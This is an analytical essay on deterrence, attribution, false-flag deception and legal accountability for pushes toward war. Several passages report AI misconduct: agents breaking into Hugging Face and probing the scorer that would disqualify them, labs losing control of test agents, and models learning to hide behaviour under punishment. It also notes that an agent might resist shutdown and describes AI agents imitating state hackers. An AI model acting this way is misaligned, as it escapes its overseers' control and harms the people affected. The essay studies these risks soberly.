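Evidence that makes attribution more certain can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. Suppose that the United States sometimes retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, though it could be a false alarm. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find after a quarter of its attacks. When they don't find it, they now have more reason to suspect a false alarm. In the example, the United States retaliates after a third of the apparent attacks where the snippet is missing, whereas before the discovery it retaliated after two thirds of all apparent attacks. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

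A defender can do better by committing to a retaliation policy in advance, because it will then carry out threats it might otherwise abandon after an attack. As a result, all the attackers attack less often. In one example, the best policy is to retaliate more often after strong evidence but to stop retaliating after ambiguous evidence, because attacks have become rarer and a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms.

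### Catalytic war and false flags

In this model, an attacker benefits only by escaping punishment when the defender retaliates against somebody else. But a third party that provokes a catalytic war does so to cause that misdirected retaliation.

*A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) was an early academic treatment of the idea. At the time, people mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened and that many people thought the idea unworkable. He argues that it is becoming more plausible, because a group that wants nuclear destruction may now find it easier to deceive a nuclear power than to build a bomb.

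The usual method would be a false flag, an operation disguised as somebody else's. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues extend their model to examine which country an attacker will imitate. Other things being equal, the attacker will prefer a country that is aggressive, whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, and whose methods are easy to copy. North Korea was already highly suspect because of its earlier hacking.

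In the expected-penalty example, a false flag that cut the chance of correct attribution from 50 to 20 per cent would reduce the expected penalty from 30 to 12, which would not deter a forgery worth 20. The possibility of a false flag also helps guilty countries that never use one. In the early 2000s hackers stole American military data in a series of intrusions called Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) explains that rogue civilians or another country might have made China look responsible.

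The United States came closer to acting on a mistake in 1998. While preparing for possible military action against Iraq, it discovered intrusions into its military networks that came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. They had no plan to start a war, but someone who wanted to start one might have timed an intrusion for the same moment.

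Promising automatic retaliation is dangerous when a third party can fake the source of an attack, because it lets the third party predict what its deception will achieve. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage a hack that looked Chinese. He recommended a severe response when the evidence is good and restraint otherwise.

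A catalyst takes one extra risk, because exposure would give it two enemies. If both victims punished it equally, the penalty in the example would double to 200. Even with a false flag, the expected penalty would be 24, and the forgery would no longer be worthwhile. But this assumes that both victims could still investigate and punish after the war, which a nuclear war might well prevent.

### Does AI make confident attribution impossible?

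Generous and colleagues worry about hard-to-trace weapons, including sophisticated cyberattacks and biological weapons that take effect long after release. There is a stronger version of their argument that AI defeats attribution. If an AI system can imitate any attacker, traces that point to one country prove nothing, so the chance of correct attribution falls towards that of a guess, and the expected penalty falls with it.

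The most direct evidence comes from *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents imitated five known hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea in 20 trials on practice networks. In the ten trials on an ordinary business network, the agents broke in, and 55 to 80 per cent of their techniques matched the published profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone with access to such an AI model could now pass for a foreign state's hackers.

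The other results make the imitation look less impressive. In the ten trials on a military-style network, which was better segmented, the attackers made almost no progress. The agents all behaved alike at the start of an attack, whichever group they were meant to imitate. Claude Opus 4.6 played every attacker, so other models might leave different traces. Matching a published profile is also easier than fooling an investigator who has unpublished evidence.

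Much of that evidence has nothing to do with technical style. American analysts used an intercepted message to confirm the source of the false report of May 1967, and Apis's own confession revealed his involvement. Using an AI system that copies a rival's methods perfectly does not stop an accomplice from talking, though it may reduce the number of accomplices.

Investigators can use AI too. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents built to help attribute cyberattacks. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) proposes hiding AI agents in decoy files. If a thief copied the files, the agents could record clues on the thief's computer, such as its language settings and time zone, though a careful attacker could fake a time zone. These tools and proposals are not evidence that investigators are ahead of attackers.

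Deterrence does not need confident attribution. With a penalty of 100 and a 60 per cent chance of detection, the chance of naming the right government could fall from 50 per cent to just above 33 per cent and the expected penalty would still exceed a gain of 20. The evidence so far suggests that AI weakens attribution based on an attacker's habits, not that it makes attribution impossible. AI may do more harm to a government's ability to prove its case publicly. An intelligence agency may be sure of the culprit because of a source it cannot reveal, while its allies see only traces that anybody could have forged and refuse to join in the punishment.

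### Who is being deterred?

An expected penalty can deter only someone who knows about it and cares. Governments usually do, but some are easier to deter than others. Baliga and colleagues argue that a defender should direct its strongest threats at the adversaries it can most easily deter. These may not be the most aggressive ones, since a threat won't stop a government that will attack whatever happens.

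Governments may also misread one another's threats. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) contrasts Western ideas of deterrence with the Russian one, which includes continuous military and non-military pressure in both peace and war. A move that one side intends as a warning may look to the other like the start of an attack, and AI systems built on one side's assumptions could repeat the misreading faster. Even a well-understood threat may not deter. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria the advertising deters the attacker, but in another the defender benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more.

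The person who decides on a secret push may not be the one who suffers for it. Apis acted without his government's approval, but Austria-Hungary still went to war with Serbia. A threat against a state deters such an official only if he cares what happens to the state, or if his superiors fear the threat enough to control him.

A company that sells a decision-support system has little reason to want a war, so penalties would mainly discourage carelessness, such as failing to test for bias. Companies respond to lost contracts and legal liability, but they may also hold the records that would prove their fault. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested an extreme version of this conflict of interest. Ten AI agents belonging to three organisations lived in a simulated town, where one organisation kept the only log and judged every complaint. When the researchers programmed that organisation to cheat,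 its agents committed 71 crimes, and it upheld none of the 42 complaints filed but all 55 of its own false accusations. When each organisation checked every action for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. This result follows largely from the design, and the researchers helped to design the system they were testing, but it shows why the chance of detection is a weak deterrent if the suspect controls the log.

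*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Giving them such interests might make matters worse, because an agent with its own money could come into conflict with the people it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried punishing agents in their town, all of which ran on one Grok model. In the study where agents could report crimes from anywhere, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, which was instructed to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 punishments and kept committing crimes.

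The penalties were too small for this result to show that AI agents ignore punishment. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points when a shared record made proof certain and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. Both are less than the 80 points gained, so even a perfectly calculating agent would have kept offending. The other agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it was certain. They may have been responding to the risk, or to their instructions, which stated that proof was certain.

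AI agents that expect a penalty can also respond by trying to evade it. *Deviant Machines* warns that if training is the only way to punish a model, the punishment may teach it to hide what it does. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face expected to be disqualified and responded by looking for information about the automated scorer.

A model with a bias that nobody has noticed cannot be deterred from acting on it, because the model has not weighed a gain against a risk. Deterrence can only affect the developer's decision about how carefully to test the model.

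### Making the push fail

Governments can also discourage an act by making it unlikely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Suppose that Norland checks urgent reports well enough to catch four forgeries in five before the cabinet acts on them. The expected value of a forgery that would have been worth 20 then falls to 4, which is less than the expected penalty of 5 under the strict rule that requires proof of causal weight. Checking also strengthens the threat of punishment by making detection more likely.

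Denial also works when nobody knows who made the push, or when whoever made it cannot be threatened. In the simulated town, a rule that refused forbidden actions before they took effect blocked all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues admit that such a rule cannot detect whether a permitted message is misleading. A decision-support system does its harm through permitted messages, so its users would need other checks, such as comparing its summary with the original reports.

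The economist Thomas Schelling made the case for denial in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). He considered false alarms, accidents and mischief by third parties, and insisted that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Governments cannot prevent every accident, so they should also make it harder for an accident to produce a hasty decision.

Schelling argued that leaders decide hastily when they believe that whoever strikes first has an enormous advantage. A country whose missiles would survive a surprise attack can wait for better evidence. Its rival knows this, so it has less reason to fear a panicked strike and can wait too. Schelling therefore preferred spending on forces that could survive a surprise attack without warning to relying on warning systems that gave leaders a few minutes to choose. Those leaders would have to risk either starting a war over a false alarm or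 losing the ability to retaliate.

Schelling also wanted rivals to be able to reassure each other directly. After an unexplained explosion, for example, each could tell the other that it regarded the event as an accident and ask it not to react. Once both had gone on high alert, they would need a way to stand down together, because whichever side did so first would be vulnerable to attack. Observers might help confirm that neither side was preparing an attack, but they might also help an enemy find its targets.

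The Modern War Institute recommends similar measures against digital deception, including authentication codes, backup systems and better training. It also imagines a country using back channels to convince its rival that reports of suspicious missile movements are false. A denial alone is weak evidence, since a country planning an attack would deny it too. Israel could easily discredit the AWD News story because Pakistan had no other sign of an attack. In a real crisis, with troops at the border, the rival would want evidence it could check, so Schelling's observers might matter more than a telephone line.

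Checks also help only if they reach people who want to know the answer. A United Nations investigation in October 1966 had cast doubt on Moscow's claims about Israeli troops, yet Nasser mobilised when Moscow repeated them in May 1967. If he wanted a reason to mobilise, another investigation might not have stopped him.

Verification takes time, and a forger can choose a story that leaves very little. Norland's cabinet received a warning during the night that Sudland would attack at dawn. The ministers could have waited for someone to check its signature only if they believed their army would survive a first strike.

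## Who can be held to account when nobody's share can be proved?

Suppose Norland learns five years after the war which foreign officer forged the attack order. The officer admits it but says the war would probably have happened anyway, citing the commission's estimate of a 17 per cent chance that the war depended on the forgery. He might mean that he did nothing very wrong, which is a weak claim, or that no court can hold him liable for the war, which is often right.

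### A thousand torturers

*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) retells a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit invented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that gives an imperceptible electric shock to each of the same thousand victims. They all press at once, and the victims suffer eight hours of agony. Any one torturer can truthfully say that no victim would have felt a difference if he had stayed at home. Parfit thought that each of them still acts just as wrongly as a torturer who gives a thousand such shocks to a single victim.

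Parfit had two possible explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. Each may act wrongly because he adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, which makes a large total, or the wrong may lie in what the torturers do together. To compare these explanations, Parfit imagined a lone torturer whose victims are already in pain from natural causes. This man belongs to no group, so only the first explanation implies that he acts wrongly. Parfit at first preferred the second explanation, which he considered less controversial. In a later printing he asked how it could matter whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other people or with nature.

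A forger in a crisis is much like the lone torturer, because the rivalry, the massed troops and the frightened ministers were already there, and the people responsible for them were not his accomplices. McMahan argues that this makes no moral difference, though he knows of philosophers who disagree. In his view, the wrongness of an act depends partly on the size of the harm it adds to. He imagines a thousand people who each give one barely perceptible shock to a thousand different victims, so that a million people feel a slight pain. Each person causes as much total pain as one of Parfit's torturers but acts less wrongly. On this view, the forger's act is worse because it adds to a harm as large as a war, even if other people were responsible for most of the war's causes.

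### A small chance of a whole war

The comparison fails in one respect, because each torturer is certain to add a tiny amount of pain, whereas the forger has a small chance of making the difference between war and peace. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses acts like the forger's, and *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) explains his argument with the purchase of a chicken. Suppose that a shop orders chickens by the hundred, so that only one purchase in a hundred triggers an order for a hundred more birds. For a customer who cannot tell which purchase that will be, the expected effect of buying a chicken is the death of one chicken.

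The same arithmetic applies to the forged report, with its 200,000 expected deaths. If expected harm determines how wrong an act is, the forger has committed the full wrong as soon as he sends the report, even if the peace holds.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this answer. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he argues that people may know enough about the slack in a supply chain to be confident that no threshold is near, in which case the average effect of a purchase overstates the effect of theirs. The forger could say the same about a cabinet that was going to vote eleven to nothing for war, but only if he knew that beforehand, and outsiders rarely know how ministers will vote. The excuse also sounds odd from a forger because, while someone who buys a chicken can eat it whether or not the purchase affects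 supply, a forged attack order has no use except to influence a cabinet. A forger who was sure that it would change nothing would have had little reason to forge it.

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* points out, in a discussion of voting, that people often confuse the excuse that an act made no difference with the excuse that nobody could tell which outcome would be better. Apis relied on the second excuse when he wrote that he had hoped to avert a war by killing the archduke. That defence depends on whether his belief was reasonable, and it would be no better or worse if the assassination had been certain to change history.

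### Acts with no chance of making a difference

An act that has no chance of making a difference cannot be condemned for its expected harm, and Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, holds that such acts exist. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, illustrates the difficulty with another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man a single extra drop. If most people contribute, they relieve the men's suffering, yet it seems that one pint more or less would not change how any man feels.

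Some philosophers answer that people should pour in their water because that would be taking part in a good project. Nefsky thinks this does not help, because somebody who believes the pint is useless will also wonder how pouring it in counts as doing their part. If taking part only means showing support, holding up a banner would do just as well. Her own view is that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Voters in a large election often seem to think this way, since they feel they are helping their candidate without expecting one vote to decide the result. In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, so that we may have no reason to help in any.

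This theory isn't needed to condemn an attack order that might turn a vote. It matters more when intelligence is slanted slowly, as when fifty analysts each drop one caveat and no reader would have noticed if any single caveat had stayed in. Nefsky thinks the duty in everyday cases, such as driving less because of climate change, is imperfect, meaning that people have to do the right thing often enough but not on every occasion. If the analysts' duty were similar, an inquiry could not condemn an analyst for a single missing caveat and would have to examine what that analyst left out over months. A deliberate forgery is different because it is a deception whether or not it has any effect.

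### Many hands and learning machines

So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. AI adds contributors from outside the government. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American military contracts for language models, including Defense Llama, a planning tool that Scale AI made by further training a model from Meta. If the tool gave slanted advice, Meta could blame Scale AI's training, Scale AI could blame the officers who relied on the advice, and the officers could blame the tool.

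Thompson argued that officials remain personally responsible for what they contribute, unless they acted under compulsion or out of unavoidable ignorance. They cannot excuse themselves on the grounds that somebody else would have done the same, and each official's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. An inquiry can examine what each official knew and could have done. It may find that each made a small, forgivable mistake, in which case nobody deserves much blame for a terrible result.

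In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a related problem he called the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it and can foresee what it will do. A machine that learns may follow rules that its makers never wrote and its users cannot predict. Matthias argued that holding the makers or the users responsible in such cases would be unjust.

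People can be responsible for using a system without being able to predict its every action. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models that developers have since replaced. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. A ministry that bought Llama 3.1 after seeing those averages would have chosen the greater risk, even though nobody could have predicted which building either model would choose next. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. This argument does not cover a fault that no reasonable test would have found, though a legislature could still choose to make people who did nothing wrong liable for it.

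### More likely than not

Civil courts in Britain and the United States usually require a claimant to show that the defendant's act more likely than not caused the harm. The forger's 17 per cent falls far short. In general, a push would have to more than double the risk of war to meet this standard. A claimant who meets it normally recovers the whole loss and one who doesn't recovers nothing, so the rule can award too much or too little. The table assumes a hundred crises with a push in each, and that no push prevents a war.

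| Risk of war without and with the push | Wars that follow | Wars that the pushes caused | Wars the forger pays for under the usual rule | Payment if each award is reduced to the probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 12 | 2 | 0 | 17% of 12 wars, or 2 |
| 2% and 5% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 60% of 5 wars, or 3 |

Reducing each award would make the total correct in both rows. English judges have tried something close to this for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers who had breathed in asbestos at several firms could not prove which firm's fibres had made them ill. In 2002 the House of Lords let them succeed by showing that an employer had materially increased the risk, and in 2006 it limited each employer's payment to its share of that risk. Parliament reversed the limit for mesothelioma within months, because victims could not recover full compensation when a former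 employer had gone out of business. Courts have kept the exception narrow. It works for asbestos because every employer added the same kind of risk, whereas a forged report and an arms race add different kinds.

Criminal courts can often convict someone without deciding what share of the harm they caused. A person who shoots at somebody and misses may be guilty of attempted murder, and a drunk driver commits an offence without hitting anyone. English law has an offence that closely resembles the forged attack order. Under the Criminal Law Act 1977, someone who reports a bomb knowing there is none can go to prison for up to seven years, even if nobody believed the report. The prosecution has to prove that the message was false and that the defendant sent it intending to deceive.

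The law of attempts also requires intent, so it would not apply to the maker of a biased decision-support system. An offence of creating a danger could apply if it covered carelessness.

There is no general equivalent of the bomb hoax offence between states. The parties to a 1936 League of Nations convention promised to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements the broadcasters knew, or should have known, were incorrect. Because that promise applied to broadcasts, it would not cover a forgery carried by a courier.

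### A failure to prevent

In 2007 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled on Serbia's responsibility for the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica in July 1995. The judges found that the killings were genocide but that Serbia had not directed or controlled them. They also cleared Serbia of complicity, because Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew, when they supplied aid to those forces, that genocide was about to take place or was under way.

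The judges nevertheless found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Its leaders had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs, should have known of a serious risk, and did nothing. The judges considered it irrelevant whether a Serbian effort would have succeeded. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, and several states doing so might together achieve what one could not. This reasoning resembles the water cart case, since a state cannot excuse itself by saying that its own contribution would have been too small.

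The judges awarded Bosnia no compensation because they were not sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. That uncertainty did not affect their finding that Serbia had broken the law, so Bosnia still received a declaration of the breach.

The duty to prevent genocide does not extend to wars in general. The older Corfu Channel case deals more closely with secret acts. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain suspected that Yugoslavia had laid the mines but could not prove it. In 1949 the Court held Albania liable anyway, because nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government knowing, and it had warned no one. The judges awarded Britain about £844,000, but the two governments settled the debt only in the 1990s.

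The judges in the Corfu Channel case never found out who had laid the mines, but they still held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about them. A government that knew of a forgery passing through its territory and said nothing might be held responsible today on similar grounds. So might the Serbian government of 1914, if it knew of the plot against the archduke and modern law had applied.

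### Several armies in the Congo

The Court had to deal with many causes at once in Uganda's case. In 2005 it found that Uganda had unlawfully invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo and occupied its Ituri district, during a war that also involved Rwanda and many militias. In 2022 it had to decide how much Uganda owed. Congo asked for more than $11 billion and attributed 180,000 civilian deaths to Uganda.

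The judges held that other causes did not in themselves excuse Uganda. They said one state may sometimes have to pay for damage that several caused, while in other cases a court should divide the responsibility. For Ituri, they reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda had to show that a particular injury did not result from its failures as the occupying power.

The judges concluded that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths, and awarded $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people. They rejected a large claim for damage to the Congolese economy because Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain link between the damage and Uganda's conduct. They accepted that the evidence could not support precise figures, so they used no formula and relied on a range of possible figures and on fairness.

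If the judges in 2007 had been willing to estimate in this way, Bosnia might have received some money. But the cases differ because Ugandan soldiers did some of the killing themselves, while Serbia failed to stop killings by others. A forger who never controlled any part of Norland looks more like Serbia on this point, and a court would have less reason to make him disprove the causal link.

### Helping another state to do wrong

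In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out a general rule for states that help others break the law, in Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. The Commission explained in its commentary that the help must be significant but need not be essential, and that the helper should not necessarily compensate for everything that followed, only for the consequences of its own conduct. Establishing responsibility therefore requires only a rough estimate of the helper's contribution, while setting compensation requires a more exact one.

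Article 16 applies more clearly to a government that secretly gives an aggressor fuel or targeting data than to one that deceives the aggressor. Norland's ministers believed they were defending themselves, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can make such an attack lawful. If it can, the forger's government did not help with a wrongful act and would instead have to answer for the deception itself. It may never have to do so in court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and a government with a secret to protect has little reason to accept it.

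### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, under the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for civil penalties.

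All the agents that joined the attack were OpenAI's, so Bonta can establish the company's liability without proving how much each agent contributed. A public nuisance can be a continuing danger. To prove that kind of nuisance, Bonta has to link OpenAI's practices to the danger, which is easier than linking them to a particular disaster.

The number of incidents may matter more. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

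A few days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. They are asking only for court orders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, which officials attributed to an Anthropic model. A judge could order a company to prevent such tips without deciding whether this one had misled any detective. A suit over a false warning of war, a much more serious matter, would have a similar legal advantage.

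Both suits are about AI agents that companies failed to control, not about what armed forces do with the models they buy. That distinction may not last, since Drinkall lists a June 2025 contract under which OpenAI was to develop agents for warfighting and decision-making. But a suit over a slanted military briefing would face extra obstacles. American courts generally protect a supplier if its military equipment met government-approved specifications and it warned the government of the dangers it knew about. The government can also keep secret evidence out of court.

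### Europe's presumptions about causes

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 deals with compensation, where it is hardest to avoid deciding how much each cause contributed. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not at fault.

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions make this easier:

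- A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was ordered to produce.
- It must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- It must presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

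The company can try to rebut each presumption. It cannot reduce its liability to the victim merely because someone else's act also contributed to the harm, so the supplier of a defective system could not escape liability by blaming the official who followed the system's advice.

Suppose Norland had the same law, and a woman whose son died in the war sued the maker of the cabinet's decision-support system. A war is hardly a typical result of a slanted summary, as a missed tumour is of a defective diagnostic program, so she would probably have to show that a link was likely. Courts have yet to settle how probable the link must be, but a 17 per cent chance is unlikely to satisfy them. The directive would help her most if the company had refused to produce its logs, because a court would then presume that the system was defective, though she would still have to connect the defect with the war.

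In practice the directive would rarely apply to military use, although, unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not expressly exclude it. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a ministry could not use it to recover the cost of a war. A government would usually be immune in foreign courts for what its armed forces did, and a supplier might argue that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The families in Minab would probably have no claim under the directive, because the American military did not obtain Maven on the European market.

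### What each form of accountability requires

Every form of accountability in the table depends on detection. The forms differ in whom investigators must identify, what that person or state must have known or intended, and how much proof of causal weight is needed.

| Form of accountability | Who has to be identified | Knowledge or intent | Causal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for a hoax or an attempt | The author | Intent | None |
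| A penalty or court order for a dangerous practice | Whoever runs the practice | Depends on the law | Only a link between the practice and the danger |
| A finding that a state failed to prevent genocide or to warn of a known danger | The state that had the duty, even if the author of the act is unknown | It knew, or should have known, of the danger | None for the breach |
| Responsibility for aiding another state's wrongful act | The helper and the state it helped | Knowledge of the circumstances | A significant contribution, which need not be decisive |
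| Compensation for a defective product in the EU | The manufacturer or another company in the supply chain | None | A causal link, which a court may have to presume |
| Compensation in an ordinary civil suit | The defendant | Depends on the claim | Usually a probability above one half |
| Compensation from a state at the International Court of Justice | The responsible state | Depends on the breach | A sufficiently direct and certain link, sometimes with a rough estimate of the damage |

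A duty to report AI incidents is easier to apply than any of these, because a company can comply before anyone knows what an incident contributed to. Governments can also act without a court, for example by expelling diplomats over a forgery once they are satisfied about who was behind it.

The officer who forged Norland's attack order could therefore go to prison for the forgery, and his government could lose allies and trade over it, but the families of the dead could still receive no compensation for the war. Compensation for losses on that scale has usually come from a political settlement such as the Treaty of Versailles. Article 231 of that treaty made Germany liable without a judge deciding how large its share of the responsibility was.

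## What can be learned from a near-catastrophe whose causes are uncertain?

A near-catastrophe is a crisis or failure that could have ended in mass death but did not. A government can learn the same things from one as from a war, with far less harm, but only if somebody finds out what happened. If Norland's cabinet had voted for peace on the fourth night, there would have been no commission or lawsuit by a mother. The forged attack order might have stayed in a ministry safe, and the forger could have tried again.

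A lost war often brings down the government that fought it, and its successors may open the files. After a crisis that ends in peace, the same officials, weapons and procedures usually remain in place, so there are both good and bad reasons to keep the papers secret. An officer who nearly made a terrible mistake will seldom admit it, and a colleague who stopped him cannot take the credit without exposing him. The rival government may not even know that anything happened. These missing records also affect what historians can say about wars. To explain why war came in 1914 and not earlier, for example, they need to know how close the earlier crises came to war.

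### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The American crews hunting them did not know about the warheads, as Burr and Blanton (2002) explain in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 27 October, hours after Soviet forces had shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, destroyers dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to make one of the submarines, B-59, surface. Its crew was exhausted, could not reach Moscow and could easily have mistaken the charges for real ones.

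Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team on board, gave the best-known account of what followed. He says that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all" (translated from Mozgovoi 2002, *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*). Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

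Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive (2022). In his version, B-59 was already on the surface when low-flying aircraft, searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. According to Peace News, which summarises a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, two crew members remembered Savitsky giving such an order while the boat was still submerged, and one described a second order on the surface.

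None of these men saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but his only known public statement about it was a talk in Moscow in 1997, in which he left out his own part and used the word "nuclear" only when he mentioned a newspaper headline. He said instead that a blinded captain might have dived on instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had given any such order. Ketov was one of those commanders, so by 2012 he had either changed his mind or become more willing to talk.

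*The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea* (Voorhees, 2023) compares nine published accounts and finds many contradictions. It concludes that no participant deserves to be called the man who saved the world, and that the peaceful outcome was not a matter of luck. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, also thinks the chance of nuclear war from this incident was very small, though he adds that nobody can calculate the probability of a war that did not happen. Orlov's dramatic quotation, published forty years later, is weak evidence of what Savitsky said. But several men on board remembered an order, and Arkhipov's evasive talk is easier to explain if he was protecting a colleague.

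The incident on B-59 stayed secret for decades. The commanders' draft report to Moscow, written in December 1962, does not mention it. A Russian journalist published the story in 1995, and most people outside Russia learned of it only after a conference in Havana in October 2002. Until then the American navy did not know there was anything to learn, and the Soviet commanders who knew had apparently kept the incident from their own leaders.

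Some lessons do not depend on whose memory is right. In every version, a crew with a nuclear weapon had lost contact with headquarters and received signals it could mistake for an attack. The ships sending those signals did not know what the submarine carried. A navy could design clearer signals and put a lock on the torpedo without knowing what Savitsky shouted. Orlov thought an accident with the torpedo was a greater danger than a deliberate shot. But the conclusion that one calm officer is enough to prevent a nuclear war relies on the part of the story with the weakest evidence.

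### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. They held a similar exercise every year, but relations with Moscow were unusually bad that year. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people. The United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the change but instructed American forces not to raise their own readiness.

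Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 stated firmly that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. Perroots came to believe they had, and protested when he retired in 1989. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, then read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), concluded that the United States might have placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The report became public only in October 2015, after the National Security Archive (2015) had fought for twelve years for its release. The archive announced that the review proved the war scare had been real.

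The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he traces most of the evidence to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain and later published several versions of his recollections. Miles searched the archives of other Warsaw Pact countries and found little alarm. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear release communications and believed they would recognise a real order. When the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters.

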